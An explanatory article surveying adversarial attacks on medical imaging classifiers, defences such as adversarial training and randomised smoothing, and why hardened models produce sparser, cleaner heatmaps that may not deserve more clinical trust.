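# Explanations from adversarially hardened diagnostic models and whether clinicians can trust them

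## Attacks on diagnostic models, defences against them, and heatmap explanations

A diagnostic image model takes a medical scan and returns a score for how likely it is to show a disease, such as a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray. Most are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular scan got a high score. Developers therefore often supply a heatmap, a coloured overlay that shows how much each pixel or region mattered to the model's output.

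An attacker can alter a scan too slightly for a radiologist to notice and turn a diagnostic model's confident right answer into a confident wrong one. Researchers have found ways to harden models against such changes. This hardening also changes the models' heatmaps, often making them look more sensible to a doctor. That doesn't settle whether the doctor should rely on them more, because a heatmap can look sensible and still be wrong about what drove the model's score.

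### From scan to score

A digital scan is a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel, or three for a colour image. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe the convolutional network, the usual type for images. Each layer slides a set of small learned filters over the previous layer's output, sets negative results to zero (an operation called ReLU) and often keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood. In their network for everyday photographs, early layers responded to corners and edges, and later ones to dog faces or whole keyboards. The last layers combine these responses into one number per class, the class score, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities.

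Training adjusts the filters to reduce a loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Backpropagation calculates how the loss would change with each weight in the network, and training then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation can also continue past the first layer to the image, giving each pixel a gradient that measures how much the loss, or the class score, would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Attackers use this pixel gradient to choose their changes to the image, and several kinds of heatmap consist almost entirely of it. Because attacks and these heatmaps both use the gradient, a defence against attacks can also affect explanations.

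### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to cause the model to make a mistake. The perturbation budget, ε, is the maximum size of that change in a stated norm, usually the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel. For an image with brightness values from 0 to 255, a budget of 4/255 lets each pixel change by at most four grey levels.

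Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, built three classifiers from public data, one each for diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs, pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays, and melanoma in skin images. They attacked each classifier with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02, first with full access to the model and then by transferring perturbations from a separately trained model of the same design.

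| Images | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacker has the model | Accuracy, attacker has a similar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Chest X-ray | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Skin | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% |

Random guessing would score about 50% on these two-way questions, so the perturbations pushed the model towards wrong answers rather than just making it less accurate. Under the full-access attack, its average confidence in those wrong answers was 100%. More training data did not solve the problem. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) trained a standard model (one with no defence) on nearly 200,000 chest X-rays, and budgets of 0.01 or less still badly distorted its output. Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Diagnostics*, attacked a standard fracture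 detector with a budget of 4/255 and reduced its accuracy from 93.48% to 0%.

Finlayson and colleagues describe financial motives for attacking diagnostic models. If an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only when a model confirms the diagnosis, a dermatologist who earns a fee per procedure could perturb borderline images to get paid for more removals. A company running a drug trial could do the same to follow-up scans if a model measures how far the tumours have shrunk. An insurer could perturb mildly positive retinal images so that fewer patients qualify for surgery. Swapping in another patient's scan would be cruder and easier to catch, since X-rays and retinal images are often as individual as fingerprints, whereas a perturbed image can still be matched to the right patient.

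All of these cases are hypothetical, and they assume that models decide payments and trial results. Research on the insurance motive has also moved to claims records. *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection* (Pang and Li, 2025) describes an attack on fraud detectors that alters these records, not scans.

Vulnerability to attack matters even to a hospital that expects no fraud. If an invisible change to an image can move the model's score from one extreme to the other, the score depends at least partly on patterns that radiologists do not use. An accurate heatmap of that model may well look strange to a radiologist, so there is some reason to doubt one that looks familiar.

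### Can radiologists spot the altered images?

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) tested a model and five breast-imaging radiologists on altered mammograms. An image generator inserted cancer-like tissue into negative mammograms and removed cancerous tissue from positive ones, rather than adding tiny perturbations. The model's answer flipped on 251 of the 363 images (69.1%) that it had originally classified correctly. It flipped more often when the generator removed a cancer (42 of 44) than when it inserted one (209 of 319).

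The radiologists instead marked each of 436 images, half of them fake, as real, not real or unsure. Each caught between 29% and 71% of the fakes. A lesson with 100 side-by-side pairs of real and fake images helped some radiologists and hurt others. Afterwards, one caught 65% of the fakes, up from 51%, but recognised only 49% of the real images, down from 65%. The least experienced radiologist caught 27% of the fakes, down from 44%.

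The 69.1% is easy to overinterpret, because a model that reports cancer after someone has added cancer-like tissue to a breast image has responded to visible evidence, and a radiologist might well have done the same. The study cannot settle whether radiologists would have, because it tested how well the five specialist readers detected forged images and did not ask them for a diagnosis.

Clinicians cannot see small perturbations, but the anatomy in the scan still looks the same. Zhou and colleagues point out that an expert may therefore notice that the model's answer does not fit the image. This safeguard works only while the clinician reads the scan independently, and a persuasive heatmap beside the wrong answer could weaken it.

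### Adversarial training and randomised smoothing

A hardened model is one that resists small adversarial changes. The most widely known recipe comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote attack and defence as a single problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

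Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\mathcal{D}$ the data distribution, $\theta$ the model's weights, $\delta$ the perturbation and $L$ the loss. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget ε that raises the loss most. The trainer then chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation, which is the outer minimization. Standard training is the special case ε = 0.

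Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so adversarial training searches for an approximate solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD is the most common algorithm for finding perturbations under an ℓ∞ bound, according to *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*. It runs as follows for each training image.

1. Add random noise within the budget, to get a starting image $x^0$.
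2. Pass the current image through the model and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss, ignoring the size of the gradient and keeping only its sign.
4. If a pixel has strayed further than ε from its original value, set it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times.

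In symbols, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

where $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ is the projection back into the allowed set around the original image. For small colour photographs Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and seven steps of size 2. Take a pixel with brightness 100, which may range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 97 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it moves through 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107, overshoots to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. The trainer then updates the weights on the finished image with its original, correct label. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes just one such step. With large budgets, models that trained against it learned to resist that single step and still failed against PGD.

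Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD finds the worst perturbation by restarting it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, which is good evidence, though not proof, that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better. Adversarial training still gave only partial protection. On the colour photographs, it lowered a network's accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%, and a 20-step attack reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 45.8%.

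Medical results on easier two-way tasks look better. The best hardened fracture detector that Najafi and colleagues tested kept 86.96% accuracy under an attack that reduced the standard detector's accuracy to zero. Han and colleagues trained a chest X-ray model with a budget of 0.005 and found only a limited loss of performance under attack. Six radiologists also rated the model's heatmaps.

Randomised smoothing hardens a model without changing the model itself. It adds random noise to many copies of the scan, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer leads by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no perturbation within a certain radius can change it.

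Each defence covers only the kind of change that its budget or radius describes. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) used an attack that was not limited by a pixel budget. They had an image generator redraw each X-ray and tuned its text prompt until the classifier failed. For one multi-disease classifier, the attack lowered AUROC from 0.80 to 0.44. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random diseased scan above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing. Retraining with 75% adversarial samples raised it only to 0.54.

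A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images in the single-disease test, but for only 73.8% in the multi-disease test. The generator may therefore have changed the apparent disease in about a quarter of the multi-disease images, and for those images a changed answer from the model is not clearly an error. This problem affects the single-disease result less, but both results need confirmation from more readers.

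### Five ways to compute a heatmap

The simplest heatmap is the pixel gradient itself. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of pixels and the size of each weight is a natural measure of that pixel's importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. For a grey-scale scan and class $c$ with score $S_c$, the map is

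$$M_{ij} = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(I)}{\partial I_{ij}}\right|_{I=I_0}$$

and it costs one backward pass through the network. A high value marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot. That is sensitivity, which differs from contribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the gap with a one-pixel network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the map gives no importance to the only input there is.

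Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, usually black, to the actual scan $x$. With $F$ for the model's output, pixel $i$ gets

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \alpha(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here α marks the position along the line and is unrelated to PGD's step size. In the one-pixel example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the rise in the output. The values assigned to the pixels always add up to the difference between the output for the scan and the output for the baseline. In practice, the integral takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations.

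The sum does not determine a single correct map. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that replacing the straight line with any other path preserves the total but can change each pixel's share. The baseline also affects the map. With a black baseline, black pixels get almost no weight however much the model depends on them, because the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) describes this drawback. It is a serious flaw in radiology because a pneumothorax is air, which looks dark on a chest X-ray.

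DeepLIFT (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*) also works from a reference image, but needs only one backward pass. It runs both the scan and the reference through the network and records how much each neuron's activation differs between the two. Working back from the output, it divides each neuron's difference among that neuron's inputs until it reaches the pixels. Ordinary backpropagation uses the slope at one point, whereas DeepLIFT uses the ratio of two finite changes, so it can still register an input's contribution where the slope is zero. The contributions again sum to the total change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the finite ratios break the chain rule, so two networks that compute the same function can receive different maps.

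Grad-CAM heatmaps lack fine detail. A network's last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids, each recording where a learned feature occurs in the image. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell and averages it over each grid to get one weight per feature. It then takes the weighted sum of the grids, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result over the image. For a common network, the map is only 14 by 14 cells. Each cell spans 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 input, so a hairline fracture and the healthy bone beside it can share a colour.

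Occlusion covers part of an image and measures how the model's output changes, without using gradients. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the dog's ball was still visible, the top prediction became "tennis ball". In another photograph, the strongest feature inside the network was the lettering on a car, but the output depended most on a wheel.

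This is the closest of the five methods to a direct experiment on the model, but it is slow, and the size of the square affects the result. It also fails when evidence is redundant. If either of two lung nodules is enough for a high score, covering one doesn't change the score, so the map shows neither as important.

### Four properties of a heatmap

Doctors and engineers often mean different things by a "good" heatmap. Suppose a model gives a chest X-ray a cancer score of 0.94. The X-ray shows a tumour in the left lung and, in the top corner, a metal letter that technicians at one hospital place on scans from the cancer ward. Covering the tumour lowers the score only to 0.93, but covering the letter lowers it to 0.15. The model has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not a sign of the disease.

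A heatmap could highlight only the tumour even though the model's output depends on the letter. Its *localisation*, the overlap with the region that experts mark as pathological, would be excellent. Selvaraju and colleagues measured localisation partly with the "pointing game", which counts how often the hottest point of a map falls inside the marked region, and this map would score a hit. Its *faithfulness*, how well it identifies the parts of the image that the output depends on, would be very poor. The map could still have high *stability*, which means that it changes little when the image changes slightly and the diagnosis does not. For example, it might not change at all if the scan were brightened very slightly. It would also have high *sparsity* if nearly all its weight were on a few hundred pixels. The map would then do well on three of the four properties, but a clinician who relied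 on it would be misled when the next patient had a tumour and no letter.

A second map that highlighted the letter would be faithful to the model but fail on localisation, and it would look broken to a radiologist. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that faults in a heatmap method are hard to tell apart from faults in the model. The obvious test of faithfulness is to alter the highest-scoring pixels and see whether the output drops, but it may drop only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data.

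Tests of an explanation's stability need to cover deliberate tampering as well as ordinary noise. *Adversarial Examples on XAI-Enabled DT for Smart Healthcare Systems* notes that an attacker can alter the explanation without changing the prediction. This may lead someone to a wrong decision with no visible fault in the model's answer.

### Trust and appropriate reliance

Even a faithful heatmap is useful in the clinic only if it improves decisions. Stated trust is how much confidence clinicians say they have in a model. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Stated trust can rise while appropriate reliance falls, or the reverse.

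In a hypothetical example, a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly on 90 of 100 scans. Without heatmaps, a clinician follows the model on 85 of the 90 right answers and 3 of the 10 wrong ones, making 92 correct diagnoses. With heatmaps, the same clinician finds the model more convincing and follows it on 88 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones. Agreement with the model rises from 88 cases to 97, and a questionnaire would probably show higher trust too, but correct diagnoses fall from 92 to 89.

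Selvaraju and colleagues had something like this distinction in mind when they wrote of "appropriate trust". In their experiments, a finer-grained variant of Grad-CAM helped untrained people pick out the stronger of two networks even when both gave the same predictions. But a clinician usually has only one model and has to judge its answers one at a time. To measure that kind of reliance, an experiment has to include enough cases that the model gets wrong to estimate how often clinicians overrule it.

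## Why adversarial training produces cleaner gradient maps

The pixel gradient of a standard image model usually looks like random noise. After adversarial training, a network of the same design tends to produce a gradient that follows the edges and shapes in the picture. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) highlighted this as an unexpected benefit, because the training objective has no term for how the gradient looks.

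In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured the effect with the Gini index, a sparsity score that is 0 when all pixels have equal weight and close to 1 when one pixel has nearly all the weight. They averaged the index over 1,000 test images that all their models classified correctly.

| Images | Gini, standard | Gini, adversarially trained | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, adversarially trained |
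|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.54 | 0.74 | 89.9% | 79.9% |
| Small photographs | 0.49 | 0.68 | 90.9% | 80.5% |
| Larger photographs | 0.51 | 0.53 | 96.3% | 70.8% |

None of these are medical images, and the size of the effect varies a lot. On the larger photographs, where the budget was 1/255 instead of 0.1, adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 25 points and hardly changed the Gini index. The sparser maps also sometimes left out relevant parts of the object.

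### From an attack to a penalty on the gradient

Within a small budget, the loss changes almost linearly with the perturbation δ, so

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i \delta_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

An attacker who may move every pixel by up to ε does the most damage by moving each one the full distance, upwards where its gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative. Pixel $i$ then adds $\varepsilon\,|\partial L/\partial x_i|$ to the loss, and over the whole image

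$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of absolute values. Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side. To first order, then, it minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the total size of the gradient map.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derive this for any way of measuring the attack, and point out that the effects of adversarial changes add up across pixels, while those of random changes mostly cancel. In a 224 by 224 pixel image where every gradient has size 0.01, an attacker who changes each pixel by ε raises the loss by about 502ε, while random changes of the same size typically move it by about 2.2ε. Thousands of faint gradients, each too small to matter alone, can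 therefore make up most of a model's vulnerability, and these same gradients make a heatmap look like static.

The approximation is accurate only if the gradient stays nearly constant across the whole perturbation budget. No theorem guarantees this for a deep network at the budgets used in practice, but the experiments are reassuring. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the size of the gradient closely predicted the damage from attacks, and that penalising the gradient directly protected models even against attacks that take many steps.

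The ℓ1 penalty changes the pattern of the gradient as well as its size. The pattern matters because heatmap software usually rescales each map to its own maximum, so shrinking the whole gradient in proportion would make no visible difference. Lowering a pixel's gradient by a small amount $t$ reduces the ℓ1 penalty by $\varepsilon t$, however small the gradient already is. A pixel's gradient therefore falls to zero if its evidence reduces the loss by less than $\varepsilon$ per unit of gradient. With a penalty on squared gradients, the reduction shrinks as the gradient approaches zero, so faint gradients remain.

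The penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, while a heatmap usually shows the gradient of the class score. For a two-class detector with the usual logistic loss, these gradients differ only by a factor that is the same for every pixel, so their patterns match. That factor is close to zero on scans the model classifies correctly with high confidence, so the penalty has little effect on them.

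### A detector with 101 pixels

Suppose a disease changes 101 pixels of a scan. One pixel is 1 on diseased scans and −1 on healthy ones, and the other 100 are each 0.1 on diseased scans and −0.1 on healthy ones. A linear detector reports disease if its weighted sum of the pixels is positive. Its margin is how far this sum lies on the correct side of zero.

Detector A gives the strong pixel weight 1 and all the others weight 0, so its margin is 1 × 1 = 1. Detector B gives the strong pixel weight 0 and each of the 100 weak pixels weight 0.1, so its margin is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

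An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε = 0.1 lowers every pixel of a diseased scan by 0.1. Detector A's total drops by 0.1, leaving a margin of 0.9. Detector B's total drops by 0.01 for each of 100 pixels, or 1 overall, leaving a margin of 0. The penalty formula gives exactly these losses, because the ℓ1 norm of the weights is 1 for A and 10 for B.

Detector B can still be useful because real pixels are noisy, and a hundred weak readings together can be as informative as one strong one. If each pixel carries independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the accuracies are as follows.

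| Detector | Margin, clean | Margin, attacked | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (one strong pixel) | 1 | 0.9 | 84% | 82% |
| B (100 weak pixels) | 1 | 0 | 84% | 50% |
| A and B added together | 2 | 0.9 | 92% | 74% |

Standard training produces the combined detector, which is the most accurate on clean scans, while adversarial training produces A, which is the most accurate under attack. A linear detector's gradient map is its weights, so adversarial training shrinks the map from 101 pixels to one and makes it look much cleaner.

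The shrinkage also stops the hardened detector from using the 100 weak pixels, which were real signs of the disease. Its map accurately shows which pixels the detector uses, but the detector now uses less of the evidence. A doctor comparing the maps would probably prefer the one-pixel version and might mistake the missing 100 pixels for noise.

In medicine, the worrying case is a faint change spread over a wide area. At a budget of 4/255, an attacker can erase any uniform difference of up to eight grey levels by darkening diseased tissue by up to four levels and brightening healthy tissue by up to four. A detector that has to withstand this attack cannot rely on such a difference, even if it is a good sign of disease.

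### Why more data does not remove the trade-off

Tsipras and colleagues proved a general version of the same conflict. In their model, the label is +1 or −1, and one feature agrees with it 95% of the time. Each of a large number $d$ of weaker features equals $\eta$ times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. If $\eta$ is at least $3/\sqrt{d}$, averaging the weak features gives more than 99% accuracy. An attacker who can change each feature by up to $2\eta$ can reverse the average of every weak feature, which reduces that accuracy to below 1%.

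In this setting, any classifier that is at least 99% accurate on clean data is at most 19% accurate under attack, even with infinite training data. Adversarial training produces a classifier that relies on the single reliable feature and is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

The proof depends on how these features are set up. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) describes very similar settings in which one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Whether diagnostic images resemble the case where accuracy and robustness conflict has to be tested, and the answer probably depends on the disease.

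Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed how adversarial training changes the weights of single-layer models in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*. They define a feature's strength as the average of its value multiplied by the correct label. If a group of features has an average strength below ε, adversarial training on average pushes the group's weights towards zero at each step, and the push is stronger the further the average is below ε. The result requires the group to be independent of all other features once the label is fixed. Neighbouring pixels in a scan are strongly related, so the result would have to apply to whole regions rather than single pixels.

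They then tested deep networks, which their proof does not cover. On small colour photographs, adversarial training raised the Gini index of integrated-gradients maps by 0.081 and lowered accuracy by 0.57%. Standard training with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights raised the index by only 0.022 and lowered accuracy by 1.51%. For single-layer models on a table of e-mail statistics, the two methods raised the index by similar amounts, 0.17 and 0.15. In a single layer the weights are the gradient, so the ℓ1 penalty acts on the gradient directly. In a deep network, sparse weights can still produce a gradient spread over the whole image, but adversarial training acts on the gradient itself.

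### A theorem for networks with a hidden layer

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended the theory to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Their training objective has three parts:

- the ordinary loss on the training images;
- for each healthy image, the most that an attacker could raise the output within the budget, and for each diseased image, the most that an attacker could lower it;
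- weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights.

The paper's labels are 0 and 1; "healthy" and "diseased" are a medical interpretation of them. If the loss is the absolute difference between output and label, and outputs lie between 0 and 1, the first two parts together are exactly adversarial training. With the more common cross-entropy loss, they are closely related to it.

The theorem describes a limit. The number of training images $n$ and the number of hidden units both go to infinity, while the budget ε and the weight decay shrink to zero at the same rate. The budget must not shrink too fast. One allowed schedule has as many hidden units as images and $\varepsilon = n^{-1/3}$, which means a budget of 0.1 for a thousand images and 0.01 for a million. Under these conditions, the best networks have a subsequence that converges to a classifier $f$ with the lowest possible expected loss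 and, among all such classifiers, the smallest value of

$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,\bigl(\mu_0(x)+\mu_1(x)\bigr)\,dx \;+\; \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the densities of the two classes of image. The Barron semi-norm $[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$ measures how large the weights of a very wide network must be to represent $f$, and α is the limiting ratio of weight decay to budget. The first term is the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient map. This is the same penalty that came from the Taylor expansion, here derived in a proof about nonlinear networks.

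In this limit, the budget shrinks to zero, so the penalty only selects among equally good classifiers and never sacrifices accuracy for a cleaner map. The 101-pixel detector lost real evidence because its budget stayed at 0.1, and hospitals would also use a fixed budget. The theorem therefore doesn't show that hardening has no drawbacks.

The tie-break explanation also requires several functions to share the lowest expected loss. The theorem assumes that images can occur everywhere in the space it considers. Under this assumption, only one function has the lowest expected cross-entropy loss, so there is no tie for the penalty to break. Most diagnostic models use cross-entropy, so the sparsity in their gradient maps has to come from the penalty at a finite budget, which the first-order argument describes but the limit theorem does not.

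Lunk and colleagues illustrate a real tie between two classes with two-dimensional data in which the labels in a central square are random, with each class equally likely. Standard training produced a highly irregular boundary through the square. Adversarial training produced a boundary with stretches parallel to the axes, where only one of the two inputs affects the model's answer.

Their experiments on photographs go well beyond the theorem's assumptions. They trained 18-layer networks at several budgets, with five random seeds each, and also examined published 50-layer networks. In both, larger budgets gave smaller and sparser gradients. Even small budgets, which left accuracy close to that of standard training, made the gradients noticeably sparser. For networks with one hidden layer, trained to tell frogs from ships, they measured sparsity with the Hoyer index, which, like the Gini index,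 ignores the map's overall scale. The index rose from about 0.12 to 0.20 with adversarial training and to 0.22 with their own objective, but stayed at 0.12 with weight decay alone.

As a control, networks were trained against attacks with an ℓ2 budget, which limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images instead of the change to each pixel. This training made the networks more robust and lowered the ℓ1 norm of their gradients, but the Hoyer index, a measure of sparsity, stayed flat or fell. The sparsity of the maps therefore comes from the per-pixel budget, not from robustness in general.

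Most gradients were extremely small, but very few were exactly zero, so a blank area on the overlay means "little effect" rather than "no effect". Given a photograph of a hummingbird, the adversarially trained networks also produced sparser, more structured gradients for the wrong answers "goldfish" and "tennis ball". This is only one photograph, but it is a reason not to treat a clean map as a sign of a correct diagnosis.

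### Different budgets, different maps

If the shape of the attacker's budget determines the penalty, a developer can start from the kind of map they want and work backwards to an attack. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, did this. In place of a hard budget, they charge the attacker a cost $h(\delta)$ for each perturbation. With $g$ for the gradient of the loss, the first-order gain from the best attack is

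$$h^*(g) = \max_\delta\,\{\delta\cdot g - h(\delta)\}$$

which mathematicians call the Fenchel conjugate of $h$. Training against that attacker adds the penalty $h^*(g)$ to the loss.

| What the attacker may do | Penalty on the gradient | Intended map |
|---|---|---|
| Change each pixel by up to ε | $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1$ | A few separate pixels |
| Change each patch by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε | ε times the sum of the patches' ℓ2 norms | A few whole patches |
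| Change each pixel by ε₁ for free, and by more at a rising cost | $\varepsilon_1\lVert g\rVert_1+\varepsilon_2\lVert g\rVert_2^2$ ("elastic net") | A few pixels, with a steadier selection |

For a lung opacity that covers a region, connected patches would make more sense than scattered dots.

Gong and colleagues compared these versions on a ten-class set of photographs. They reported sparsity and DiffROAR, which compares how much a new model learns from images missing the map's lowest-ranked pixels with how much it learns from images missing the highest-ranked ones. A higher score means the ranking picks out more useful pixels.

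| Training | Gini index | DiffROAR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.5% | 1.81% | 89.0% |
| Per pixel, ε = 0.01 | 56.7% | 2.95% | 90.5% |
| Per pixel, ε = 0.10 | 65.5% | 1.97% | 78.9% |
| Per patch, ε = 0.10 | 50.1% | 2.57% | 86.8% |
| Per patch, ε = 1.00 | 52.7% | 0.40% | 83.8% |
| Elastic net, ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.05 | 57.4% | 3.24% | 87.7% |

With the per-pixel budget, a small ε improved every measure. Raising ε tenfold made the map sparser still, but accuracy fell by more than 11 points and nearly all of the gain in DiffROAR was lost. Sparsity is easy to measure and looks good on a screen, so a developer could easily tune for it past the point where the map is most informative.

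Secondary evidence also faded from the maps in a test on an artificial dataset, as it did in the 101-pixel detector. Each image in the dataset contains a region that marks where the object is and a smaller region that identifies it. With the per-pixel budget, the share of the identifying pixels that the map found rose from 44% to 65%, but the corresponding score for both regions together fell from 9.9% to 6.4%.

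In theory, adversarial training is just a gradient penalty, so adding that penalty directly to the loss should produce the same maps. When Gong and colleagues tried this, the maps were unstructured. They attribute the result to the difficulty of optimising such a loss. That explanation is plausible, but it means the equation describes what adversarial training aims for better than how the training gets there.

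Developers can even train a map to imitate an expert. In another experiment, Gong and colleagues recorded where bird experts looked in photographs and set the penalty high everywhere else. The overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the heatmap and in the gaze record rose from 33% to 51%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. If a company did the same with radiologists' gaze, its heatmaps would resemble a radiologist's attention because of the training, so the resemblance would no longer be independent evidence that the model had learned to read scans.

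The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) cites a finding that ℓ2-trained networks were better at emphasising important features, while networks trained with a per-pixel budget were better at identifying unimportant ones. The gradient penalty explains the per-pixel result, but it explains less well why ℓ2 training makes maps look better without making them sparser.

### Gradients that resemble the image

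Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offered an explanation that does not involve sparsity. They measure robustness as the ℓ2 distance from an image to the nearest image that the model classifies differently. For a linear detector with weights $z$ and no constant term, this distance is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, z\rangle|}{\|z\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\theta|$$

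where θ is the angle between the image and the weights, both treated as long lists of numbers. The distance is greatest when the weights are proportional to the image. The weights are also the gradient map, so the most robust detector for that image has a map that is a copy of it. Etmann and colleagues call the match between the two *alignment*.

The 101-pixel detector shows how much this differs from the sparsity account. On a diseased scan without noise, A and B each have an ℓ2 distance of 1 to the decision boundary, so they are equally hard to fool with an ℓ2 attack. The combined detector, whose weights equal the scan pixel for pixel, has a distance of 1.41, and no other detector does better. Under a per-pixel budget, A is the hardest to fool, since the smallest change that brings the score to zero is 1 for A, 0.18 for the combined detector and 0.1 for B. Per-pixel robustness therefore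 leads to a map of a single pixel, while ℓ2 robustness leads to a map that reproduces the whole scan, including its weak evidence.

Two other works support the linear picture. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* analyses two overlapping clouds of data and shows that ℓ2-robust training turns the gradient towards the line joining their centres. For a diagnostic model, that line would run between the average healthy scan and the average diseased one. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) proves, for classifiers with many classes, that an image's distance to the decision boundary cannot exceed the image's length plus a term for the model's constants.

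Deep networks follow this rule only loosely. Etmann and colleagues trained networks of varying robustness by penalising the squared ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient. For everyday photographs, median alignment rose with median robustness across networks, but within any one network, a photograph's robustness did not correlate with the alignment of its map. Individual images did follow the rule for handwritten digits, where the networks behave almost linearly. For complex images, this account therefore supports only claims about averages, not about the individual patient's scan that a clinician is reading.

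The paper also warns against equating alignment, the match between image and gradient, with interpretability. Black pixels add nothing to the alignment score, just as they receive no attribution from integrated gradients with a black baseline, even if the model relies on something being absent there. Alignment also depends on how the software encodes the image, so swapping black and white in an X-ray changes the score even though the scan holds the same information.

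Other researchers study a looser property, *perceptually aligned gradients*. A model has it if changing an image along the gradient towards a class adds features that people associate with that class. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) tested whether the connection also holds in reverse, so that training a model to have such gradients makes it robust. They trained networks only on unaltered images and rewarded gradients that pointed in a chosen direction. On small colour photographs, a standard network had 93.6% accuracy, which fell to 0% under an ℓ2 attack. A network trained with target gradients from an image generator had 78.6% accuracy, and 55.4% under the same attack. Adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks gave 86.8% and 60.8%.

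So training a network to produce gradients that look right can also make it robust, even when the target images are poor. In one version, Ganz and colleagues picked a single arbitrary training image for each class and trained the network to point every gradient towards it. That network still kept 46.6% accuracy under attack. A single image of a frog shows little of what frogs have in common, but a network can apparently gain most of the robustness from such targets.

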